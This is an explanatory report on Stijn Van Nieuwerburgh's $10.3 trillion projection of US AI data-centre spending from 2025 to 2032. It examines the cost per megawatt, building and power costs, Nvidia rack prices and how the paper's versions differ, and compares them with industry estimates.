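# Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection of US AI infrastructure spending, 2025–2032

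## What the $10.3 trillion figure measures

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School, estimates that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centers, power infrastructure and computing equipment for artificial intelligence from 2025 through 2032. The estimate appears in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper about how companies and investors are paying for this infrastructure.

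AI systems run on specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands at large sites called campuses, each with its own heavy-duty cooling and electrical connections. Van Nieuwerburgh bases his national projection on the cost of a typical campus, which he estimates at about $41 billion for 1 gigawatt (GW) of capacity. He expects builders to complete 183 GW of new capacity by 2032 and a further 118 GW later. Spending on all these projects from 2025 through 2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That would be a larger share of GDP than the United States invested in its railroads.

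He estimated the total to ask who can pay it. The natural candidates are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and computing companies, which in this paper are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which for the first time would exceed the cash that the five companies' operations bring in. Outside investors therefore supply a growing part of the money, and most of the paper is about what they own and could lose. According to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026), he told reporters that these risks will reach pension funds.

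### The versions of the paper

Several versions of the paper are circulating, with different totals. Van Nieuwerburgh presented an early version on March 19, 2026 in a Princeton University webinar, listed on the host's page as Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). His March 20 version had a lower total, $8.2 trillion.

The $10.3 trillion figure comes from the September 4 draft, which Van Nieuwerburgh wrote for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, a journal and twice-yearly conference run by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. He presented the draft at the conference on September 24–25. On October 5, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' work ahead of journal publication, issued a further version as working paper 35865. The total in that version is lower again, at just under $9 trillion.

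On October 8 Van Nieuwerburgh discussed the paper with Aaron Klein, a senior fellow at Brookings, on the institution's economics podcast. Klein pressed him on several of the model's assumptions, which makes them easier to follow in the interview than in the paper. The episode's page, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), lists the September figures of $10.3 trillion and 3.63%. 许's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, reproduced the conversation in translation.

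### What the total includes

The $10.3 trillion is capital expenditure inside the United States on data center buildings, power infrastructure and IT equipment. Power infrastructure includes substations, high-voltage lines and connections to the grid. IT equipment is the largest part and covers all the computing hardware inside the buildings: chips, servers, networking and storage. Manufacturers sell much of this hardware by the rack, a cabinet of servers that technicians install as a unit.

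The $10.3 trillion figure covers only new capacity, so it excludes data centers that were already running before 2025. Companies had spent the 2025 share and much of the 2026 share before the September draft appeared, so the figure is partly an estimate of past spending.

The $10.3 trillion figure does not depend on the market value of the companies involved, as EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) points out. If the share price of the chip maker Nvidia doubles, the total does not change. The figure also excludes data centers abroad, although the hyperscalers build many of those. It excludes the annual costs of running a data center once it opens, such as electricity, staff and repairs, because they do not count as investment here.

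The total overlaps only partly with the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, but the two are easy to confuse because the press tends to report them together. The companies' figures cover their spending worldwide and for every purpose, including Amazon's warehouses, while Van Nieuwerburgh's total covers assets on US soil, whoever pays for them. For example, Meta holds 20% of the venture developing its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). A count of physical capacity includes the whole campus, however the partners divide the cost in their accounts.

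### Why the unit is the gigawatt

Data centers differ too much in floor area and equipment for a count of buildings to mean anything, so the industry measures their size by electric power. Capacity is the power that a data center can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts; 1 GW is 1,000 MW. The campus that Van Nieuwerburgh uses as his reference has a capacity of 200 MW. Running without pause, it would consume about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average US households. Scaled up in proportion, 183 GW would match roughly 156 million households, which is more than the country has. (The scaling is a reconstruction from his campus figure.)

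Some of that power runs cooling systems or is lost as heat before it reaches the computers. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, which is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A value of 1 would mean no overhead. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes 1.2, so about 167 MW of his campus's 200 MW reaches the computers.

His reference campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt of total power. Counting only the 167 MW that reach the computers, the cost is about $49 million per megawatt (again a reconstruction). His cost is comparable with another estimate only if both use the same kind of megawatt, since the definition alone can account for a 20% gap.

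Capacity in gigawatts also doesn't measure how much computing a data center can do. In the interview, Klein asked why the cost of a campus doesn't fall when computing power has been getting cheaper for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh answered that he measures data centers in megawatts rather than calculations per second. Better chips do more calculations per watt, but the newest racks may still cost more than the ones they replace, and developers use the savings to train larger models. So a gigawatt built in 2032 should do far more computing than one built in 2025, and in his model it also costs more. According to 许's translation, he expects cheaper computing to raise demand for computing, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

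### The calculation in outline

The model has four ingredients: a cost per megawatt, a quantity of capacity, a timetable and a forecast of GDP.

The cost is the $41 million just described, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment and one-third for buildings and power infrastructure. In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said that this is the price for 2025 and that he raises it by 4% a year, which is the model's cost growth. The quantity comes from the pipeline, the list of all data center projects that companies have announced, planned or begun to build, after a deduction for those he expects to fail. The timetable is needed because builders pay for a campus over the years before it opens. The total therefore includes money spent in 2031 on a campus that opens in 2034, though the 183 GW does not include that campus.

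In simplified form, each year's spending is:

capacity paid for in that year × $41 billion per GW × 1.04 for every year since 2025

The $10.3 trillion total is the sum of spending over the eight years, and it covers more than the price of 183 GW. A rough check with the headline numbers shows this, though the arithmetic is a reconstruction and does not come from the paper. At the 2025 price, 183 GW costs about $7.5 trillion. Cost growth of 4% a year explains part of the gap, since it raises the price of a gigawatt to about $54 billion after seven years. But even at that price, all 183 GW would cost only $9.9 trillion. At least $0.4 trillion must therefore be early spending on projects that open after 2032. The true amount must be a good deal larger, because builders pay for much of the 183 GW in earlier years, when prices are lower.

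The last step is to divide the spending by nominal GDP, the value of a year's national output in that year's prices. Nominal GDP is appropriate because the cost of a megawatt is also in current prices. Dividing that cost by a GDP that excludes price rises would overstate the share. Spread evenly, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year. The 3.63% is an average over the period, so individual years can be higher or lower. The percentage compares the size of the spending with the size of GDP, and does not mean that AI construction will make up 3.63% of US output, because much of the hardware is imported and imports do not add to GDP.

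### A central scenario

Brookings says on its page for the paper, *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), that the boom "could demand" 3.6% of GDP a year, but on its podcast page it says the buildout "will total" $10.3 trillion. The first wording is closer to what the model can support. In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh called 3.6% his central estimate, and when he compared it with earlier investment booms he added that false precision was not the point. The second decimal in 3.63% comes from the arithmetic and does not indicate how accurate the estimate is.

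The scenario depends mostly on how many planned projects get built. EconoTimes reports that the model covers planned projects rather than funded or finished ones, and that it counts only half of the capacity for which developers have given no completion date. In the central case, according to EconoTimes, about 227 GW of the pipeline is never completed. That is more than two-fifths of all the capacity in the model. Nobody can know the right deduction for unfinished projects in advance, and a different one would change the total. The same is true of the 4% cost growth and the rate of economic growth.

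The October version lowers the total to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year, according to EconoTimes, which adds that neither version explains the change. The total fell by more than a tenth even though the capacity in operation by 2032 in the central case rose from 183 GW in the September version to 188 GW. The cost of a typical 200 MW campus stayed at about $8.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), so cheaper campuses don't explain the drop.

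That article also says the October case "leaves later proposals out", which could explain a drop of this size if it means that spending on projects due after 2032 no longer counts, or counts for less. At $41 billion to $54 billion per gigawatt, 188 GW would cost $7.7 trillion to $10.1 trillion (a reconstructed range), and $9 trillion is well within that range without any later projects. Slower cost growth or a different timetable could also have caused the drop, and the reported figures are not enough to tell which did. Van Nieuwerburgh was still using 3.6% in the podcast interview, three days after the date on the NBER version.

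## The cost of the buildings and the power supply

The building and its power supply account for about a third of the cost of the 200 MW reference campus. Van Nieuwerburgh prices the building, which he calls the data center facility, at roughly $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion, and the power infrastructure at $2 million per megawatt, or about $0.4 billion. Together they make up $13 million of the total $41 million per megawatt. Applying that $13 million to 183 GW gives a reconstructed cost of about $2.4 trillion at 2025 prices. Each error of $1 million per megawatt would change this figure by $183 billion.

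### What each sum buys

A campus of this size takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, because a low-voltage line carrying the same power would need impractically thick cables. A substation lowers the voltage, and breakers and switches, together called switchgear, distribute the power to the buildings and cut it off in a fault. During an outage, batteries called uninterruptible power supplies keep the computers running until backup generators start. A cooling plant carries away the heat.

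The $0.4 billion covers the grid end of the power supply, which Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft lists as substations, transmission upgrades and grid interconnection. On the usual definition of a data center facility, the $2.2 billion covers the building shell, the cooling plant and the on-site electrical plant. It is unclear whether it also covers land. He calls this part of the campus "real estate", which would normally include land, but he describes the $11 million as a construction cost, and the property firm JLL leaves land out of its construction figures.

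Most of the expensive equipment is electrical. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines account for about 6% of a data center's total cost including chips, transformers for 5% and uninterruptible power supplies for 4%, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Cooling accounts for another 4%, and all the mechanical and electrical systems together make up nearly a third of the total.

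### Cooling and electrical systems for dense racks

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. A rack of conventional servers often drew 5–10 kilowatts (kW), and fans could cool it. Van Nieuwerburgh's reference rack, with 72 Nvidia AI chips, draws roughly 142 kW. To carry that much heat away with air that warms by 15°C on its way through, fans would have to push nearly 8 cubic meters of air through one cabinet every second. Water warming by the same amount would do the job at a little over 2 liters a second. (Both flow rates are reconstructions from the physical properties of air and water.)

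In the slides for his March webinar, *Data Centers* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh puts the limit of ordinary air cooling at about 10–15 kW per rack. Water-cooled panels on the back of the rack raise the limit to 20–30 kW. At around 100 kW, operators pump coolant through metal plates attached to the chips, now the mainstream method for AI. Beyond 200 kW, they can pipe refrigerant to the chips or submerge whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. He expects racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to draw between 130 and more than 250 kW, so a building with today's standard cooling may not suit the chips its owner wants to install a few years later.

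Dense racks also need heavier wiring, because current rises in proportion to power at a given voltage. A 142 kW rack needs much thicker conductors and larger breakers than a 10 kW rack.

AI data centers cost only slightly more per megawatt to build than traditional ones. In *AI data center rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*, the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend compared US projects of similar computing capacity and found that the AI data centers cost 7–10% more. JLL puts the premium for liquid cooling at 10%. The difference is probably small because one AI rack draws about as much power as twenty conventional racks of 7 kW, so it needs about the same capacity in transformers, batteries and generators. Putting that load in one cabinet complicates the cooling and wiring but saves floor space.

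VnExpress' *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* gives a much larger increase of 20–40%, largely from cooling and electrical upgrades. The article draws on Turner & Townsend but gives no like-for-like comparison, so the 7–10% range is the better guide to US costs. Even that range is provisional. Turner & Townsend warns in *Data centre construction cost trends* that AI facility costs vary widely and that extensive global benchmarks do not yet exist.

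### The $11 million compared with construction surveys

Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million is the price per megawatt of total power, while Turner & Townsend gives costs per megawatt of IT load, the power that reaches the computers. By our reconstruction, his price is $13.2 million per megawatt of IT load.

Van Nieuwerburgh may have switched from measuring IT load to measuring total power between drafts. In March he equated a 200 MW data center with roughly two thousand racks at a little over 100 kW each, which leaves no power for cooling the building. In September he fitted about 1,170 racks of 142 kW into the same 200 MW, which leaves about 33 MW for overhead. He kept the price of the facility at $2.2 billion, or $11 million per MW. That price is right if the $11 million came from a survey of total power. If the survey measured IT load, the September campus should cost only about $1.8 billion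 to build, and the $8.2 billion total for the campus would be about 5% too high.

Several recent publications give construction costs for comparison. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* summarizes a 2026 cost guide from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. The *Midyear Outlook* (2026) from its competitor CBRE prices the most demanding projects. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives a range. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives an average for US construction, and Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits* includes Turner & Townsend's price for Silicon Valley.

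| Estimate | $ million per MW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 11 | AI training campus, per MW of total power |
| Cushman & Wakefield, in CRE Daily | 8.9–23.3 | All-in cost on undeveloped sites in the US and Canada, without chips |
| CBRE | 14–16 | Average for the most demanding high-density builds |
| Cleary Gottlieb | 8–14 | AI data center without chips and servers |
| ChinaTalk | 10 | US average, applied to a 400 MW site |
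| Turner & Townsend, in Nasni Consultants | 13.3 | Air-cooled site in Silicon Valley, per MW of IT load |

Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million falls within the two wide ranges, but so would almost any plausible number. The Silicon Valley price is more informative because its unit is known. Adding the 7–10% premium for AI raises it to between $14.2 million and $14.6 million per megawatt of IT load, or about $12 million per megawatt of total power (a reconstruction). That is only about 9% more than Van Nieuwerburgh's rate. Since Silicon Valley is one of the most expensive construction markets in the world, $11 million looks reasonable as a national average, and perhaps slightly high.

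CBRE's range, by contrast, puts the cost of the most demanding AI buildings above Van Nieuwerburgh's assumption, by 27–45% if the range refers to total power and by 6–21% if it refers to IT load. The range is for the top of the market, but a campus full of 142 kW racks arguably belongs there.

Some estimates in this field appear to agree because they share data. The research organization Epoch AI has its own cost model of a 1 GW data center, but it takes the construction cost from Turner & Townsend's index and adds the same 7–10%. The Carnegie Endowment's model, which Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), builds on both the index and Epoch AI's model, so neither model is an independent check on the index.

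Cushman & Wakefield found that construction costs per megawatt had risen by an average of 21% since the fourth quarter of 2024, or at least 10% a year. The firm attributes the rise to supply shortages, skilled workers' wages, land and the price of critical components, according to IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW*. Switchgear costs 60% more, CRE Daily reports, and some equipment takes more than two years to arrive. Turner & Townsend measured a slower rise of 5.5% in 2025, but only for traditional data centers.

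Both rates exceed the 4% annual cost growth in Van Nieuwerburgh's model, but his 4% applies to the whole campus, and the facility is only about a quarter of that cost. The starting price is a bigger concern. He described $11 million as the current cost in March 2026 and kept the same $2.2 billion in September. If the $11 million dates from late 2024, a 21% rise would take it to $13.3 million.

### Whether the $2 million includes power plants

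The projection's power supply cost almost certainly excludes power plants. The power items in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft are all grid works, and in September he again mentions only substations, high-voltage connections and grid interconnection. His March slides do mention data centers that build their own generation, but as a development risk, not as a cost of the campus. Readers could easily think power plants are included because Brookings's podcast page says the investment includes "power systems", which could mean power plants.

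Prices support the narrow reading. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center that runs on its own gas turbines or engines until the grid connection is ready. They found that doubling the cost of turbines would reduce the site's lifetime value by $168 million. That loss should roughly equal the extra spending on turbines, which implies a price of about $1.7 million per megawatt, or probably somewhat more because tax deductions would offset part of the spending. Bernstein's breakdown gives a similar price. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* lists shares and dollar amounts that imply a total of about $30–35 billion per gigawatt. Generators and turbines make up 6% of that, or $1.8–2.1 million per megawatt, though this may include backup generators. Both prices are derived from the sources' figures, not quoted from them. A developer with $2 million per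 megawatt could therefore buy the generating equipment or the grid works, but probably not both.

These prices cover equipment at the data center, not large power stations. A utility-scale gas plant also needs land, a fuel supply and its own grid connection, so its full cost per megawatt can be quite different.

How much the omission matters depends on who builds the power plants. About 30% of planned US data centers expect to use on-site power, according to an analysis by the energy research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The main attraction is speed, since they estimate that a US project with on-site power takes 18 months to start operating, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid. They also estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center $543 million, more than three times what it would lose if turbine prices doubled.

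For a campus that buys its own turbines, an extra $2 million per megawatt would raise the total cost by about 5%. If such campuses made up 30% of all capacity, the average cost would rise by about 1.5% (a reconstruction). Like Van Nieuwerburgh, Epoch AI simplifies its model by assuming that the grid supplies all the power, and it notes that on-site generation would probably raise the cost of the facility.

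Other campuses will rely on plants that an energy company owns. For example, NRG plans a 1.2 GW gas plant in Texas for an unnamed hyperscaler, which would pay for the plant's capacity over at least 15 years, according to the industry newsletter Keel Infra. The hyperscaler would record those payments as running costs, so they would not appear in the price of a campus. The plant would still be new US investment made because of AI, so the $10.3 trillion projection omits part of the capital that the whole economy must commit to the buildout.

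The $2 million is harder to test as a price for grid works alone, because KPMG, the accounting firm, excludes major grid reinforcements from its construction benchmark on the grounds that they vary so much between projects. A uniform rate per megawatt is also a simplification. A developer can't buy half a substation, and a campus beside a strong transmission line needs much less new equipment than one that has to wait for a long line to be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that such costs rise in steps but are typically small compared with total spending. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus they are about 5% of the total, so an error of half would change the total by only 2–3%.

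### Meta's Hyperion as a check on cost

Van Nieuwerburgh's rates can be checked against Meta's Hyperion campus, which his March draft lists at approximately 2.0 GW of capacity and around $30 billion of total investment. At $11 million per megawatt for buildings and $2 million per megawatt for power infrastructure, 2 GW would cost $26 billion. The actual investment is about 15% higher.

The $30 billion cannot include much computing equipment, because a 2 GW campus would cost $82 billion at the full $41 million per megawatt. The split also fits how hyperscalers pay for data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that they mostly buy the IT equipment with their own money and use outside debt for buildings and power.

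The $30 billion is the combined debt and equity value of the venture that owns the campus, not a construction budget, so it may differ from what the builders will spend. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides give the more exact sum of $30.425 billion for 2.06 GW. The venture issued $27.3 billion of debt, and Meta sold 80% of the equity for $2.5 billion, which values all the equity at $3.125 billion. The debt and equity add up to exactly $30.425 billion.

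Interest could explain the whole gap. The debt carries a rate of 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year, and Meta's leases don't begin until 2029. If the venture pays three years of interest out of the money it raised, about $25 billion remains for the campus, or $12.1 million per megawatt. Earnings on the cash that it has not yet spent would raise that figure somewhat. The gap would also close if the 2.06 GW is IT load: total power would then be about 2.5 GW, and the full $30.4 billion would come to $12.3 million per megawatt. (These are reconstructions.)

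Hyperion therefore supports a combined price of between $12 million and $15 million per megawatt, a range that includes Van Nieuwerburgh's $13 million. The financing total does not separate the building from the grid works, so it is not a check on either rate alone.

The $30 billion in financing covers only the first 2,060 MW of the Hyperion campus, which MSCI (2026), a financial data firm, expects to reach 5,000 MW when complete. Dividing $30 billion by the full 5,000 MW gives $6 million per megawatt, which understates the cost. The final cost of the first 2,060 MW could also be higher than $30 billion, since Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Meta bears the risk of construction overruns.

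## The cost of the chips and other computing equipment

IT equipment accounts for about $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh budgets for the 200 MW reference campus. That is $28 million per megawatt of total power, more than twice the combined cost of the building and power supply. A 10% error in the price of the equipment would therefore change the campus's total cost more than a 20% error in everything else.

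### From megawatts to racks

At a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, 166.7 MW reaches the computers. In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumes they are all Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Each rack draws 142 kW, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 GPUs. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion.

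The remaining $0.9 billion most likely pays for networking and storage outside the racks. A GB300 rack includes general-purpose processors (CPUs) and the switches that connect its 72 GPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, so the campus also needs switches and fiber to connect the racks, as well as data storage.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March slides divide the $5.6 billion into GPU servers (70%), networking (15%), storage (7%), racks and integration (5%) and CPUs (3%). Servers, CPUs and integration are parts of a finished rack and total about $4.4 billion. Networking and storage make up the other $1.2 billion. The March shares match the September rack cost if a little over a third of the networking is inside the racks (a reconstruction).

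An older Bernstein breakdown gives a similar amount for this equipment. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, switches account for about 3% of a data center's budget, storage for 1–1.5%, and network cards, data-processing cards and copper cabling for 2–3% each. Those shares add up to 10–13.5%, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $0.9 billion is 11% of the cost of his campus. Some of the cards and cables are inside the racks, though, so his figure may be slightly high.

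The estimate of 1,170 racks is probably too high. At 142 kW each, they would use 166 MW, leaving almost no power for the switches and storage that the $0.9 billion buys. Nvidia slides on the website of the hardware supplier M Computers (2025) describe a cluster of eight GB300 racks that draws 1.25 MW, including 0.15 MW for supporting equipment, or 156 kW per GPU rack. At this rate the campus would hold about 1,070 racks, costing $4.3 billion.

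Van Nieuwerburgh's allowance for cooling may err in the opposite direction. Epoch AI uses a power usage effectiveness of 1.14, based on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates for AI data centers. At that value, 175 MW would reach the computers, and the number of racks would rise again to about 1,120. Together, the two corrections lower the cost of the campus by only 2–3% (a reconstruction).

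### The same $5.6 billion in March

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the equipment cost at $5.6 billion without counting racks. He assumed that GPU-based training would take up roughly 70% of the campus's 200 MW, or 140 MW, and that the equipment would cost about $40 million per megawatt.

In September he estimated 166.7 MW of equipped power at $33.6 million per megawatt. The total cost was almost unchanged because the amount of equipped power had risen by 19% and the cost per megawatt had fallen by 16%.

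The price of a rack may be the link between the two methods. In March he assumed racks of a little over 100 kW. At exactly 100 kW, $40 million per megawatt is $4 million per rack, the same as the September price. The March campus would then contain 1,400 racks at $4 million, with networking and storage included in that price. The September campus has fewer racks at $4 million, and networking and storage cost extra. (This is a reconstruction; the March draft has no price per rack.)

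The agreement between the two methods adds little credibility to the estimate, because their price and power inputs differ. Combining the March price with the September power gives $6.7 billion of equipment and a campus cost of $46 million per megawatt. Combining the September price with the March power gives $4.7 billion and about $36 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million is in the middle of that range.

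The match could be a coincidence. He could also have used the rack calculation to explain a total he already considered reasonable, which is common and legitimate with a rounded industry estimate. But in that case the September figure isn't a second measurement, and prices from other sources are a better test.

### Rack prices in 2026

The $4 million price is in line with other estimates for the GB300, part of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack, $6–9 million for its successor, Rubin, and about $21 million for the later Rubin Ultra.

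In *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, the venture capital firm Wing VC estimates the all-in cost of a 72-GPU rack at $5.68 million. Van Nieuwerburgh's equivalent figure, with networking and storage spread over the 1,170 racks, is about $4.8 million. Wing VC's price would raise the campus's equipment cost to $6.6 billion.

The GB300 is a sensible reference for 2025 and 2026, but most of the 183 GW will open later. The research firm TrendForce expects demand for GB300 racks to last into the first half of 2027, according to 界面's *机构：英伟达AI机柜产品世代交替，预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026). It expects Vera Rubin racks to be the largest share of Nvidia's rack shipments that year. The change has already begun. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts Vera Rubin systems at 20% of the company's data center revenue for the quarter.

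卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports Bernstein's June 2026 estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million and draws 220 kW. Its 72 GPUs cost $55,000 each, nearly $4 million in all, and memory and storage add $3.2 million. Bernstein assumes that racks use about 78% of a site's power, so a 1 GW site holds roughly 3,557 racks, costing $32.3 billion. The land, building, and electrical and mechanical equipment add $15 billion, bringing the total to $47.3 billion per gigawatt.

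Bernstein estimated a total of about $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation. This is the best outside support for Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion, since both estimates count total power and cover nearly the same hardware. However, Bernstein's older breakdown implied only $30–35 billion, so even one firm's estimates have changed a lot.

The rise from $40.5 billion to $47.3 billion per gigawatt is 17%, about what the model's 4% annual cost growth would produce in four years. Expensive memory explains a large part of it. Bernstein expects the price of the fast memory attached to each GPU to climb from about $17 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when Nvidia ships these racks in volume. At historical prices, memory and storage would cost about $2 million per rack instead of $3.2 million, and the total would be about $43 billion per gigawatt, 6% above Blackwell (a reconstruction). Memory prices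 have risen and fallen sharply before, so the 17% rise may not reflect a lasting trend.

A Rubin Ultra rack costs an estimated $21 million, but the cost of equipping a campus also depends on how many racks it needs. If each rack draws several times as much power as earlier ones, a campus needs far fewer. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the rack's fast GPU memory at $1.5 million, only about 7% of the price.

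### Custom chips and other cost estimates

Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Van Nieuwerburgh's reference campus contains only Nvidia racks. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects servers with GPUs to account for 89.3% of worldwide spending on accelerated servers in 2026, and servers with other accelerators, including custom chips, to account for the other 10.7%.

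These are shares of spending, so cheaper chips would make up a larger share of capacity than of spending. If custom chips cost half as much per megawatt as GPUs, they would make up about 19% of capacity, and the average cost of equipment would be about 10% below the all-GPU price. The campus would cost about 7% less. The 50% discount is only an illustration, because Google and Amazon don't publish what their chips cost them.

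Other published estimates of total cost vary more widely. The table converts them to millions of dollars per megawatt.

| Estimate | IT equipment | Whole campus | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 28 | 41 | GB300 racks |
| Bernstein, in 卜 | not given | 40.5 | Blackwell racks |
| Bernstein, in 卜 | 32.3 | 47.3 | Vera Rubin racks |
| Cleary Gottlieb | 13–17 | 21–31 | GPUs and servers, no model named |
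| ChinaTalk | 34.5 | not given | Older Nvidia H200 servers in China |

Cleary Gottlieb's equipment cost is the difference between its ranges with and without computers. It is about half of Van Nieuwerburgh's rate, probably because it describes sites with fewer or cheaper GPUs. ChinaTalk's figure comes from a calculation that a Chinese operator would spend $13.8 billion to fill a 400 MW site with as many H200 servers as it could theoretically hold. This is an upper limit for that site, and Chinese buyers may pay different prices from American ones.

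Epoch AI's model provides another check on Van Nieuwerburgh's equipment cost of $33.6 billion per gigawatt of IT load. In the model, a data center with 1 GW of IT load costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Recovering the purchase price over three years instead of seven adds about 20 cents to the annual cost per dollar of equipment, almost regardless of the interest rate. The $6 billion difference therefore implies equipment worth about $31 billion, or $26–36 billion after allowing for rounding. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is within that range. This comparison is a reconstruction.

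### Whether an AI training campus represents the pipeline

The pipeline includes every kind of data center, but the $41 million price is for a campus that trains AI models. Some of the planned sites will answer users' requests instead (inference). This makes little difference to the price of the hardware because companies use the same racks for both. Nvidia promotes its Vera Rubin racks for inference.

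Ordinary cloud facilities are a bigger problem. They store files, host websites and run business software, mostly on servers without GPUs. Van Nieuwerburgh notes in the March draft that the building made up a larger share of the cost in earlier generations of data centers, so the computers made up a smaller share.

Van Nieuwerburgh's slides include an August 2025 forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that meeting hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 through 2028 would cost $2.9 trillion, with $1.3 trillion for data centers and $1.6 trillion for IT equipment. IT equipment is 55% of that total, compared with 68% of the cost of his campus. If buildings and power cost $13 million per megawatt, as he assumes, a 55% share for equipment implies a lower total of $29 million per megawatt (a reconstruction).

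That number is probably too low for the whole pipeline. Builders pay for a data center before they fill it with computers, so buildings account for an unusually large share of spending during rapid growth. The forecast also predates the rise in memory prices, and the mix has probably shifted further toward AI since then.

In a milder and perhaps more realistic case, a fifth of the capacity would hold ordinary servers at half the equipment cost per megawatt, and the average would fall from $41 million to about $38 million. The 70% assumption in March left some room for other kinds of equipment, but the September rack count assumes that GPU racks fill the entire IT capacity. Applying the September price to every gigawatt in the pipeline therefore probably overstates the cost somewhat, though newer racks have the opposite effect.

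### Why the cost per megawatt rises

The model measures capacity in power, not computation, so its cost per megawatt can rise while computing gets cheaper. According to Bernstein, for example, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a Blackwell rack. It draws about 55% more power than the reference GB300, so each megawatt of racks does about 2.3 times as much computing. A Vera Rubin campus costs 17% more per gigawatt, but the capital cost of a given amount of computing falls by almost half (a reconstruction).

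Nvidia advertises a much larger gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in the company's own measurements, Vera Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as GB300 systems. The test used AI agents writing software, which involves very long inputs. Bernstein's comparison uses the chips' maximum calculation speed, which is a better guide to the hardware in general but ignores improvements in memory and in communication between chips.

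Van Nieuwerburgh uses the Jevons paradox, also called the rebound effect, to explain why builders might not need fewer megawatts even if each one can do so much more. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, as Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* recounts. Coal use rose because engines that burned less coal were worth using in more places.

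In the podcast interview, Klein said that checking an account balance online cost a bank less than answering a phone call, but customers checked so much more often that the bank's total cost went up. Van Nieuwerburgh quoted a data center developer as saying that the line of uses waiting for computing power was 12 miles long, according to 许's translation.

AI has followed this pattern so far. The data firm S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy needed for a prompt to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year, and that greater efficiency is leading to more consumption. Newer uses also need more computing. Koparkar cites data showing that AI agents process 15 times as much text as a simple chat request.

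A rebound in demand can be too small to support this argument. If each new megawatt does 2.3 times as much computing, customers must want 2.3 times as much computing for builders to need even the same number of megawatts. If Nvidia's 30-fold gain were typical, demand would have to grow far more. The model has no demand curve to test whether it would. It takes the number of gigawatts from developers' plans, regardless of how much computing the chips can do. Klein remarked that the model in effect assumes that efficiency and extra demand cancel out.

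Past growth in use is also weak evidence that customers will pay, because a rise in free use may not bring an equal rise in paid use. In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh notes that companies heavily subsidize AI use, mostly through free accounts, and asks how much demand would remain if the price exceeded the cost of the computing.

The rebound effect also affects the number of megawatts more than the equipment cost per megawatt. A shortage of grid connections is a more direct reason for that cost to rise, because a company that can't get more power will pay extra for racks that do more with the power it has, which lets Nvidia charge more. If power became plentiful or a competitor offered equally efficient chips, this upward pressure would weaken, and the cost per megawatt could stay flat or fall.

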